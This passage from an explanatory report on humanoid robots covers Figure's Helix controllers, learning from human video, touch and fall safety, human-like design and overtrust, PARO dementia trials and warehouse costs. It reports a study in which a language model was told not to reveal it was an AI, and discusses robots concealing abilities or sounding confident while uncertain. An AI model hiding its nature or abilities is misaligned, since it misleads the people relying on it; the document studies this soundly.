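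2. System 1 takes those numbers, along with readings from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and sensors that track the robot's own posture. From these it calculates where every joint should be, from the legs to the individual fingers.
3. System 0 compares those targets with the actual position and motion of the body and sends commands to the motors. It does this five times for every new target from System 1.

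If a bowl is heavier than expected and the robot tips forward, System 0 can begin correcting within a thousandth of a second. System 1 adjusts its targets a few thousandths of a second later. System 2 may not need to change anything, because the goal is still to get the bowl to the counter.

The layers are separate because of a trade-off between size and speed. In the first version of Helix, from 2025, System 2 had seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A network that large can interpret an unfamiliar kitchen but runs too slowly to keep the robot from falling. System 0 has only ten million parameters. Figure's *Helix*, which announced that first version, gives the same reason for separating the slow and fast layers.

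Training System 0 also depends on the robot having a human shape, because Figure used recordings of people moving and mapped them onto the robot's joints. In simulation, the network was trained to follow those movements without falling over, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score. Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their physical conditions, so that a real floor would be one more variation. According to the company, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

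In Figure's main demonstration, the robot takes four minutes to unload a dishwasher, put the dishes away across the kitchen, and reload and start the machine. It performs 61 actions with no help from a person. When its hands are full, it shuts a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. A wheeled robot would have to put something down first. But much of what System 0 does is solve a problem that legs create, and a robot on a stable base could manage with a simpler controller.

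An autonomous humanoid and a teleoperated one can both use this bottom layer. A person in a headset could supply the joint targets instead of System 1, while System 0 keeps the robot upright.

### Learning from people at work

Language models learned from the text of the internet, but nobody has a comparable collection of robot movements. Teleoperation produces this data slowly, since each hour of it takes at least an hour of an operator's time. Figure trained the upper-body control of the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation data.

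Figure's *Project Go-Big*, from September 2025, proposes to use video of people instead. People wear cameras while they do ordinary tasks, partly in homes belonging to Brookfield, a property company that has more than 100,000. Figure argues that humanoids have a special advantage here because their "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own" (kinematics is the way the joints move).

There are good reasons to expect humanoid robots to be able to learn from first-person video of people. A camera in the head of a robot 173 centimeters tall films a kitchen counter from about the same height as a person sees it, with two hands coming into view from below. If software can work out the positions of a person's wrist and fingers from the video, it can translate them into positions for a robot with similar joints. The video also shows choices, such as where to stand and which hand should hold the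 bowl while the other opens the cupboard. A robot of any shape could learn from the video where things are and what to do first, but the viewpoint and joint positions carry over most directly to a humanoid.

Figure's first result was in navigation. After training only on human video, Helix could steer the robot through a cluttered room when given a request such as "go to the fridge." The network produced a speed and a rate of turn, which a wheeled robot could follow just as well, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether robots need legs.

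Figure then built a much larger dataset, called Index. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week, together adding about 35 minutes of activity every second. That is just under four hours a week per person. In September 2026, Figure compared two versions of its next model, Helix 2.5, that were identical except that one had first trained on Index. That version completed 56 percent of its chores in unfamiliar homes, while the other completed 8 percent. Both had practiced the three test chores elsewhere, and none of the three made up more than 1.9 percent of Index.

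Figure also trained the model on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the model's errors in predicting the robot's next movement, and Figure could closely forecast the largest run's error from the three smaller runs. That's a good reason to keep collecting data, though a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in finished chores.

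These experiments are strong evidence that recordings of people can help train a humanoid. They don't show whether a humanoid learns more from such recordings than another robot would, because Figure used the same body throughout. Robots with other bodies have also worked in new homes. *π0.5*, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, was trained on data from several kinds of robot and from the web. A wheeled robot with arms used it to clean unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. Sunday Robotics trains its wheeled home robot, Memo, on data from people wearing gloves shaped like the robot's hand. If that approach keeps working, the robot may need a hand like the one in the recordings but few other human features.

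### What video leaves out

Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over manual jobs within decades. His main objection is that skilled handling depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

He gives an example from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can still see what she is doing and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with around 1,000 in each fingertip, and different kinds respond to pressure, stretching, and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

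Brooks also argues from the history of AI. Speech recognition, image labeling and language models all learned from huge amounts of data, but only after engineers had worked out how to prepare it. They split sound into frequency bands, kept neighboring pixels together, and cut text into short pieces. People had also spent decades developing ways to record and transmit sound and pictures. Touch has no such tradition, and Brooks thinks researchers don't yet know what to record.

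A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that skeptics had similarly argued that language models would need experience of the world before they could use language well. Brooks admits that their success surprised nearly everyone, including him. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because language models are trained on text, which is also what they have to produce. A robot has to produce forces, which video doesn't directly measure.

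Figure has responded by putting touch sensors on the robot itself. The fingertips of its current model, Figure 03, can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, and cameras in its palms show objects that the hand blocks from the view of the cameras in its head. Using these sensors and cameras, Helix 02 has unscrewed a bottle cap, taken a single pill out of an organizer, pushed exactly five milliliters out of a syringe, and picked small metal parts from a pile. These tasks weaken Brooks's complaint that the company relies on vision alone, but they support his view that vision isn't enough.

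The chores in the Helix 2.5 test are a weaker answer. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already explained that robots can fold towels without a sense of touch because they can see their grip, only need to open and close their hands, and can be off by a centimeter or two without doing harm. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. At the December 2026 meeting, Musk described a dexterous and durable hand as one of the largest technical obstacles for Optimus.

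Brooks sees more promise in recording touch and movement together. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attaches a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimeters from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers, which have sensors that record touch. The data would work for any robot with the same hand, whether it walks or rolls.

### When a walking robot falls

Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size robot while it walks. Today's humanoids keep their balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors. If one falls, a leg that was pushing against the floor can swing freely and hit whatever is nearby.

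Small humanoids can lead people to underestimate this danger in larger ones. Mass grows with the cube of length, so a robot scaled up to twice the size is eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that the energy involved grows by at least as much. In a simple fall, the energy is sixteen times as great, because the heavier body also drops from twice the height. A walking robot may fall if it loses power, so an emergency stop that cuts the motors, though sensible on most machines, could make it fall on someone.

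Strong motors are a worry even when the robot stays upright. Robert Gruendel, who used to run product safety at Figure, took the company to court in November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to break a person's skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

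Makers have tried to reduce the danger by changing the robot's body. 1X opened orders for a home humanoid called NEO in October 2025. NEO has a soft body and weighs about 30 kilograms, roughly half as much as Figure 03, so a fall from the same height would have about half the energy. Figure has also put soft coverings on its robot.

A commenter on Brooks's essay, who apparently works at Agility, points out that companies already keep industrial robots away from staff in factories and warehouses, and can do the same with humanoids. The commenter called two years a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting, which would mean late 2027. Until then, a company that wants a walking humanoid has to set aside a space for it, even though the main reason for choosing a human shape was to avoid changing the workplace.

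## Do human-like faces, voices and manners help or mislead people?

People who share a kitchen with a robot can't fence it off as a factory can, so they need some way to tell what it is about to do. Designers can give the robot signals that people already know from each other, such as eyes that turn toward the cup it will pick up, or a voice that asks which cup to take. Supporters of human-like cues expect them to make a robot easier to predict and work with, while critics such as Shneiderman and Russell expect them to give people false ideas about the machine. Much depends on whether a particular cue gives people accurate information about the robot.

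### Signals people already know

In the late 1990s at MIT, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a mechanical head with big eyes and movable ears and lips. It changed its expression in response to faces, toys and tones of voice. When somebody leaned in too close for its cameras, Kismet drew back, and people tended to give it more room without being taught to. Breazeal argued that a "sociable" robot needs no manual because people learn such signals in childhood.

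Brian Duffy argued in his 2003 paper *Anthropomorphism and the Social Robot* that people attribute human qualities to machines whatever the designer does, so designers may as well use this tendency to make robots understandable. He did not want them to build an artificial human, because that would waste the strengths machines have over people.

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford collected the best-known evidence for the habit in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. In one experiment, people worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. They gave it higher marks when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, as if to spare its feelings. The computers showed only text, and the participants denied doing this.

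That result may be out of date. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in a study published in 2023, and participants no longer treated a desktop computer as a person. She suggested that people do this only with new technology. If so, some of the warmth people show toward robots today may fade as robots become ordinary, and an hour-long study would not detect the change.

Attachment might also improve teamwork. Sangseok You and Lionel Robert ran an experiment with 57 teams that worked with robots, and reported in 2018 that teams more emotionally attached to their robots performed better and were more willing to keep working together. The researchers could influence attachment by getting people to identify with the robots and the team, but they measured attachment rather than assigning it, so some teams may have grown fond of their robots because the work was going well.

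### Teammates without faces

A robot can behave like a teammate without looking like a person. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people do when they work together. Team members make a mostly unspoken agreement, the "Basic Compact", to pursue a shared goal, keep each other informed, and give notice if they drop out. A machine that joins a team would have to:

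1. enter into that agreement and report when it can't do its part;
2. keep track of what the others intend and how they are getting on;
3. act predictably, and predict the others;
4. accept new directions during the work;
5. make its state and intentions obvious;
6. interpret the signals the others give;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. treat plans as provisional and work them out jointly;
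9. help direct attention to what matters;
10. keep down the time and effort that coordination costs.

A machine does not need a face to be a good team player. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduced the essentials to two. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. An aircraft's automation does not meet the first requirement if it silently compensates for ice on one wing until it reaches its limit, then returns control to the pilots when the plane is already hard to fly. A display of how hard the automation was working would help the pilots in a way that a smiling face on the instrument panel would not.

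Klein and colleagues also identify a weakness in Breazeal's argument. People often work out what a teammate is thinking by imagining what they would think themselves, which usually fails with a machine. A human-like face encourages people to do this. Someone who sees a robot pause and look at a cracked glass may assume it has noticed the crack, because a person who paused there would have. Klein and colleagues add that a machine that keeps adapting to its user can become harder to predict, even though its designers mean to help.

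An early attempt at a robot teammate used a small wheeled vehicle with no human features. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed a way of driving robots remotely in which the robot works "as a peer" and asks its operator for help. Its software treats the person as an imperfect source of information, like the camera and the sonar. For example, if the robot can't tell whether a gap is wide enough, it sends a picture and asks whether it can drive through.

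Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, tested a robot that asks its operators questions, with eight volunteers for about an hour each. The volunteers drove the robot around a cluttered laboratory with a handheld computer, on which a small light blinked whenever the robot had a question. The researchers provoked some of the questions by feeding the robot false readings, such as a rising temperature.

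The robot's questions helped people understand what had gone wrong but also wore them out. When the robot asked how high its temperature limit should be, one volunteer set it "really high so I won't be bothered again." Another compared the repeated questions about battery power to spam and began to ignore them. Some missed questions because they were busy steering. Judged by the ten challenges, the robot reported its state well but did poorly at limiting the effort coordination took.

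The volunteers also personified the vehicle. One thought that if the robot was "not happy" with an answer, it would repeat the question "until you give in", but a cautious safety rule caused the repetition. Another complained that the robot seemed to decide how to use him. Dialogue alone can therefore give people wrong ideas about a machine, even if it has no face.

### Liking the robot and getting the job done

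Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined the results of 78 studies, with around 6,000 participants, in a 2021 meta-analysis in *Science Robotics*. Across 187 measured effects, human-like design had a medium-sized benefit, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. They found no benefit for task performance, for how safe people felt or for empathy with the robot. Human-like design helped consistently only in social uses, such as companionship.

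Researchers also disagree about what counts as human-like. In experiments on how machines should apologize, Pepper, the humanoid greeter, has usually been the more human-like robot, but *AI Apology* (2024), a review of that research, describes an experiment in which it was the less human-like one. An average over such studies therefore mixes different comparisons. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), a meta-analysis of service robots, concludes that the effect of human-likeness on customers' willingness to use a robot depends on the kind of robot and the kind of service.

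The evidence from industrial work is less favorable to human-like design. Onnasch and Clara Laura Hildebrandt had people work with a factory robot that had either a human-like or a plain design. The human-like design did not increase trust, and people judged that robot less reliable. Their trust in it also fell more steeply after it made a mistake. Its human-like features drew people's eyes away from the parts of the workspace relevant to the task, which is a safety problem beside a moving arm.

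People may even rate a robot highly while achieving less with it. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021) compared participants who saw a robot as more human-like with those who saw it as less so. The first group rated the robot as easier to use, but the second tended to reach the goal of the interaction more often. This evidence is tentative, because the difference in success fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052) and the researchers did not assign people to see the robot either way. Still, it suggests that questionnaires are a poor substitute for checking whether people reached their goal.

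Framing, or what people hear about a robot beforehand, can affect how they treat it even when the machine itself is unchanged. In a 2015 experiment, Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Breazeal asked people to hit a small insect-like toy robot with a mallet. People hesitated longer if the experimenters had given the toy a name and a life story. Such hesitation could be good for a companion robot, which people should handle gently, but would be bad for a robot meant to enter burning buildings in people's place.

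### Eyes that show where the arm will go

A robot's gaze can give people information they need. In a 2014 experiment, AJung Moon and colleagues had a two-armed robot called PR2 hand water bottles to 102 people. When the robot turned its head to look at where it would offer the bottle, people reached for the bottle earlier than when it gave no such cue. The head movement showed them where to reach before the arm arrived.

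The information matters more than the eyes, though. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed in 2013 how to put it into the movement of the arm itself. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the robot is going for the left one. The shortest path passes close to both cups, so an onlooker can't tell which the robot will take until late. If the arm swings a little to the left at the start, the onlooker knows almost at once. Dragan and colleagues call such a movement legible, and score it like this:

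legibility = ∫ P(goal | path so far) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

P is the probability an observer would give to the correct goal at time t, and T is when the movement ends. The factor T − t gives early moments more weight, because a correct guess is most useful while there is still time to react. For example, suppose three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The direct path scores 0.60 if the observer gives the left cup probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at those moments. The wider path scores about 0.87 if the probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

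The formula does not refer to a human body, so a plain arm on a wheelchair could use it. A light projected onto the table could also mark the target. A visitor can follow a robot's eyes without explanation, but this helps only if the designer connects the eyes to the robot's plan. Painted eyes, or eyes that wander to look lively, would mislead someone who had learned to rely on gaze.

Other cues are unrelated to what the robot can do. *Botson* (2026), which describes a low-cost robot for research, cites an experiment by Barrow and colleagues in which people trusted exaggerated, baby-like faces more than faces with realistic proportions. Big eyes don't make a gripper more reliable, so if people hand such a robot a full teapot because of its face, the designer has raised their trust without giving them a reason for it.

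A robot that says "I can't see behind the pot" tells a person what to fix, while one that says "I'm so excited to help!" gives no information about the task and suggests it has an inner life. IO+'s *Robots may be better than humans, just don’t always make them look human* quotes Roesler as saying that human-like behavior could make robots' actions easier to predict, which is a better reason for it than making robots charming.

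### Following a robot into the smoke

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested it in 2016 by having a robot guide people, one at a time, to a room. The robot navigated badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot reappeared and pointed toward an exit. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed its directions, including those who had seen it navigate badly.

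"We didn't expect 100 percent of people would," Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* In small follow-up trials, the robot directed people toward a dark room with no visible exit, and most still didn't leave the way they had come in. The researchers concluded that emergency robots must either work perfectly or make it obvious when they have broken down. Alan Wagner, Robinette's colleague on the study, still maintained in his 2024 talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations.

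The study didn't compare the robot with a person giving the same directions, so it doesn't support the newspaper's headline that people trust robots more than humans. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into a real fire. The study doesn't show that a human-like face was to blame either, because the robot was a wheeled machine with lighted pointers for arms. Its authority probably came from its apparent job as an emergency guide. Removing human-like cues would therefore not be enough to prevent overtrust, and a robot of any shape also needs to show when it is lost.

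### Too human, or not human enough

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, up to a point. When a robot looks almost human but has a flaw such as stiff skin or dead eyes, people feel uneasy, and they like it again only when the likeness is nearly perfect. The "uncanny valley" is the resulting dip on a graph of liking against human likeness.

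*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) combined 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect, with an average difference in people's responses of about one standard deviation. Distorted faces produced the biggest effects. In 2016, Maya Mathur and David Reichling had also found an uncanny valley when they asked people to rate photographs of 80 real robot faces, and again in a game where people decided how much money to entrust to each robot.

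Evidence from people rating whole robots is less clear. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, drew on 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots. They could not say whether liking drops at the highest levels of human likeness, because researchers had rarely used such robots. The two meta-analyses are compatible, since people do find some near-human faces disturbing, but most robots don't look human enough to have this effect. Figure's humanoid has a blank screen for a face, so raising false expectations is a bigger risk for its makers than the uncanny valley.

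### When the robot can hold a conversation

Until recently, people could tell from a robot's clumsy speech that it had limits, but language models have removed that clue. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use such models in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* They report that fluent speech leads people to expect more than the robot's cruder movements can deliver, and that language models often make overtrust worse because a confident tone hides the model's uncertainty. Most of the studies were short, so they show little about how trust changes over months.

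A robot's speech is a particularly bad guide to its dexterity. A person who can describe how to hold a wine glass can usually hold one, but a robot may give the same description in perfect English and then break the glass. In Figure's Helix, one network interprets the instruction and others control the fingers, so better language does not ensure a better grip.

*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) tested whether people could tell if a robot's words came from an AI or a human. A two-armed robot called IVO answered questions about a university building and accepted packages from 34 people. For half of them, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the replies, and for the other half, a hidden person typed them. The voice was the same for both groups. The researchers told the participants that this was a Turing test, instructed the model not to reveal that it was an AI, and delayed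 its replies to imitate typing.

Participants correctly guessed whether a person or an AI was controlling the robot in 71 of 136 interactions, or 52 percent, which is no better than chance. They usually answered "AI" whoever was in control. They took the human operator for an AI in 50 of 68 interactions and the model for a person in only 15 of 68, so the result doesn't show that the robot passed for a human. It does suggest that someone talking to a robot may not realize a stranger is controlling it.

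Adding a body doesn't always make a conversation better. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people tried an AI helper either as a voice alone or with a human figure on a screen. They rated the voice alone slightly higher for trust (7.5 out of 10 against 7.05) and higher for effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). These are simple averages from a small comparison, and the figure was not a robot.

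A robot's manner may matter more than its looks. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a study of chatbots, a chatbot's warmth predicted every outcome the researchers measured, including how human-like people thought it was. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people's trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot whose personality they adjusted. It also warns that human-likeness encourages misplaced trust and could help scammers. A company can make a chatbot warmer by changing its instructions, without making its answers more accurate, and it could do the same with a robot.

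### A seal, a switched-off seal and loneliness

PARO is a furry robot, shaped like a baby harp seal, that care homes use with people who have dementia. It moves its flippers and eyes, makes seal noises, and responds to touch and speech. These cues are lifelike but not human-like, which may be an advantage. Few people have met a real baby seal to compare it with, and people don't expect a seal to hold a conversation or fetch things.

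Trials of PARO have been short. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a systematic review, includes two small PARO trials from 2013. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest PARO trial, and *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent one.

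| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2013 | 18 | 5 weeks | Reading group | More pleasure and better quality of life, but more wandering |
| New Zealand, 2013 | 34 | 12 weeks | Crafts, films or bingo | Slightly less loneliness and depression; no main effect on quality of life |
| Moyle and colleagues | 415 | 10 weeks | PARO switched off; usual care | More looking and talking than with the switched-off PARO |
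| Inoue and colleagues | 85 | 1 month | One session a week against three | Less burden on staff with three; no significant difference in symptoms |

In the most informative comparison, Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned 28 care homes to three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO, a robotic seal, three times a week. The second group had the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and the third received only their usual care. Researchers coded videos of the residents without knowing about the other groups.

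The working PARO robot held residents' attention better than the switched-off one, with a medium-sized effect on looking at it and a small effect on talking to it. But it was not significantly better at improving mood or reducing agitation. Compared with usual care, PARO slightly increased pleasure and slightly reduced the agitation seen on video, though the staff questionnaire showed no difference in agitation. A soft toy seems to provide a good part of the comfort.

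Inoue and colleagues left the robot PARO on a table in the common room for an hour at a time and asked staff not to lead the activity. The staff's burden score fell from 5.8 to 3.0 in homes with three sessions a week and rose slightly in homes with one. This is weak evidence that more time with PARO reduces the burden on staff, because the care workers who supplied the scores knew how often it was used and the trial had no group without it. The trial also ended early because of COVID-19, and the research team included someone from the institute that developed PARO.

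*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of how robots and voice assistants affect loneliness, with 1,083 older people in total. In the studies that gave a length, the devices stayed for 2 to 12 weeks. On average, loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations, a substantial amount. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that few strongly negative results should be expected, since a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier. But the missing studies are more likely to be ones that found no effect, and their argument does not account for those.

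The studies showed no detectable difference between humanoids, pet robots and voice assistants. Only four used a robot shaped like a person or a baby, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Still, they provide no support for the claim that companionship requires a human shape.

Results from newer studies of conversational robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved among those who had an AI care robot, compared with those who didn't. In London and Osaka, 25 people who tried a companion robot with a language model liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy, and losing human contact.

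Short trials can't show what happens when someone has lived with a companion robot for years. Wang and colleagues cite Hsu and colleagues' three-year study of people with dementia as evidence that suddenly taking a robot away from someone who depends on it can cause significant harm. This is a practical risk for anyone who buys a companion robot that relies on its manufacturer. Jibo's maker, for example, closed a year after the robot went on sale.

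### Is a friendly robot a lie?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic argument that robot pets deceive people in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that owners can get much comfort from a robot pet only if they believe, at some level, that it cares about them. Since it doesn't, he thought their comfort depended on a delusion, which it was wrong to encourage even if it made them happier. Language models broaden this worry. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) collects cases in which users give a system a role, such as therapist, that it can't really fill.

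The usual reply is that people can enjoy a pretense without believing it. A child knows that a doll isn't hungry, and a theater audience knows that the actor isn't dying. On this view, a robot may act friendly as long as its user can easily find out what it is, which is roughly what Boden and colleagues recommend. The reply works well for a healthy adult with a talking vacuum cleaner but badly for PARO's main users, since a person with advanced dementia may be unable to understand or remember what the robot is.

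Defenders can answer that a harmless illusion is justified if it relieves distress. Moyle and colleagues' trial weakens that defence of PARO's robotic features, because the switched-off seal did about as well for mood and agitation. The moving seal did attract more attention, but whether that benefits residents depends on what they would otherwise have been doing. Amanda and Noel Sharkey have argued that designers can deceive people without intending to, and that the harm to look for is the loss of human care. PARO is easier to defend when it occupies residents between staff visits than when staff use it as a reason to skip visits.

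In 2020, the legal philosopher John Danaher distinguished three ways a robot can mislead people: it can give false information about the world, show signs of an ability or feeling it lacks, or conceal an ability it has. Danaher considers concealment the worst, and thinks that showing signs of a feeling may not be deception if the robot consistently acts as if it had the feeling. Few robots could meet that condition. A robot that says it cares about its owner but does nothing when the owner falls, for example, is misleading by Danaher's standard.

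Concealment is easier to judge because doing so doesn't require a theory of machine feelings. A robot misleads people if it closes its eyes while its cameras keep recording, or if it sounds automatic while a person chooses its words. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a four-week trial in Japan with 73 people who lived alone, in which a talking robot connected some of them with human operators or their own families. For an owner who knows who is on the line, such a robot works like a friendly-looking telephone, but an owner who thinks she is talking to a machine may tell it things she would never tell a stranger.

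## Does a human body make a robot more useful at work?

The argument for giving a work robot a human body is that it can do many jobs in places built for people. Its owner can check this by tracking how much work it does and what it costs. A friendly face adds little if the robot's job is to move boxes in a warehouse.

### What a fair test would need

Suppose a warehouse wants plastic totes lifted off carts and put on a conveyor. To compare robots fairly, it would give that job for several months to a humanoid on legs, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, and a machine made only for moving totes. It would count totes per hour, breakdowns, interventions and injuries, and add up everything it spent on each machine, including operators' wages and changes to the building. It would then try all three on a second and third job, because versatility is supposed to be the humanoid's advantage. The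 special-purpose machine would probably do best on the first job, so the humanoid would have to make up the difference on the others.

No maker or customer has published results like these. GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, could probably produce some. *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026) reports that the company is trying humanoids from five makers, some with legs and some with wheels. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, is more interested in better hands than in robots that can sprint.

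The blog Live in the Future estimates that moving a tote costs 53 cents with a humanoid like Agility's Digit and 60 cents with a human worker, while a pick by a special-purpose robot from Brightpick costs 3.5 cents. These are rough guesses. Picking an item isn't the same job as moving a tote, and the estimate assumes that the Brightpick robot runs every hour of the year. But if it ran for only 4,000 hours a year, as the humanoid does in the estimate, a pick would still cost less than 8 cents. A humanoid is unlikely to beat a special-purpose robot at that robot's own job, so it has to be useful where no single job would keep such a robot busy.

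### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015, robots of many shapes attempted the same tasks at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in California. DARPA wanted machines that could work in disasters such as the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where radiation kept people out. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs.

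Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-HUBO from the South Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. It had two legs and wheels, so it could kneel to roll across flat ground and stand to climb the stairs. The Florida institute IHMC came second with a two-legged Atlas robot. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which had tracks on its arms and legs, came third. Many of the walking robots fell, and videos of the falls became the best-known part of the contest. CHIMP also fell but got up by itself.

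DRC-HUBO's success is a good argument for having wheels available, though the contest can't show how much of a robot's performance came from its body and how much from its team's skill. Several other teams used the same Atlas body as IHMC and completed fewer tasks.

The robots also depended heavily on their operators. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a history of IHMC's software, describes its 2015 performance as "scrupulous direct teleoperation". The operators had a slow data link throughout and a fast one only now and then. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), about a German robot with four legs that ended in wheels, reports that operator mistakes caused failures for many teams. NimbRo's crew triggered a wrong motion in one run. Their robot also got tangled in debris, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it.

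Falls remained a problem in later trials. In *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019), a study of bomb disposal, a two-legged NASA robot succeeded in 19 of 33 timed runs and fell in 10. Even in the best case, it spent half its time standing still while its operator decided what to do. At the finals of the Avatar XPRIZE, a 2022 contest for remotely operated robots, the only humanoids that didn't fall had wheels instead of legs, according to *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023). The team still hoped legged robots would improve, because legs could cope with rough ground better than wheels.

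Walking robots have become much faster and more independent since then. IHMC's current humanoid, Alex, can go through a door or sort objects at several stations in tens of seconds, with little attention from an operator. Its developers chose and practiced those tasks, so working in a customer's building would be harder.

### What humanoids have done at work

Companies began paying for humanoids to work in warehouses and factories in 2024. There is much better published data on how much work the robots have done than on how fast they did it.

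| Robot | Job | Number of robots | Reported work | Speed against a person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at GXO | Moving totes | 3 | Over 100,000 totes | Not published |
| Digit at Schaeffler | Carrying baskets of metal parts | 3 or 8 | About a minute per trip | Not published |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Loading sheet metal for welding | 2 | Over 90,000 parts | Not published |
| Tesla's Optimus | Trial tasks in Tesla's factories | Not published | Not published | Not published |
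| UBTech's Walker S2 | Stacking boxes, checking quality | Several factories | No comparable total | 30 to 50 percent |

Agility's Digit has the longest commercial record. At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it moves totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor and stacks others on the floor. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) presents this variety of tasks as Digit's advantage over fixed arms and robot carts, which usually do one job each.

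If the count began with GXO's contract in June 2024, a hundred thousand totes by the announcement in November 2025 averages fewer than 300 per working day. One person moving 45 an hour, the rate Live in the Future assumes, could do that in under seven hours. The robots may not have run every day, so they may have been faster when they were running, but idle robots are expensive too.

Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out that GXO was still giving the same figure in October 2026. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its customers, but not how many totes a robot moves in an hour or how often a person has to step in. It also reports about 98 percent accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. If that refers to totes, about one in 50 goes wrong and somebody has to deal with it.

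Agility and its customers sometimes give different counts of the robots at work. Schaeffler, a maker of car parts, said in July 2026 that it had three Digit robots in its US plants, while Agility's slides listed eight. A Toyota factory in Canada had contracted for seven and was installing three as of April.

Digit's price is clearer than its speed. The Robot Report found in Agility's stock-market filing that a customer pays about $8,500 a month for a Digit, plus a $25,000 setup fee. In *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, Rojas (2026) spreads the setup fee over the robot's five-year life and calculates that a Digit costs about $51 an hour if it works 40 hours a week, or about $17 an hour if it works two 10-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Rojas compares these costs with Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour for a worker, including benefits.

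The large saving implied by the lower figure depends on Digit working as fast as a person. Rojas also reports that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If so, two busy Digits would cost $34 for every hour of a person's work, more than the worker costs. Any help from an operator would add to that. Kelleher has said that GXO hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects to wait a couple of years for one.

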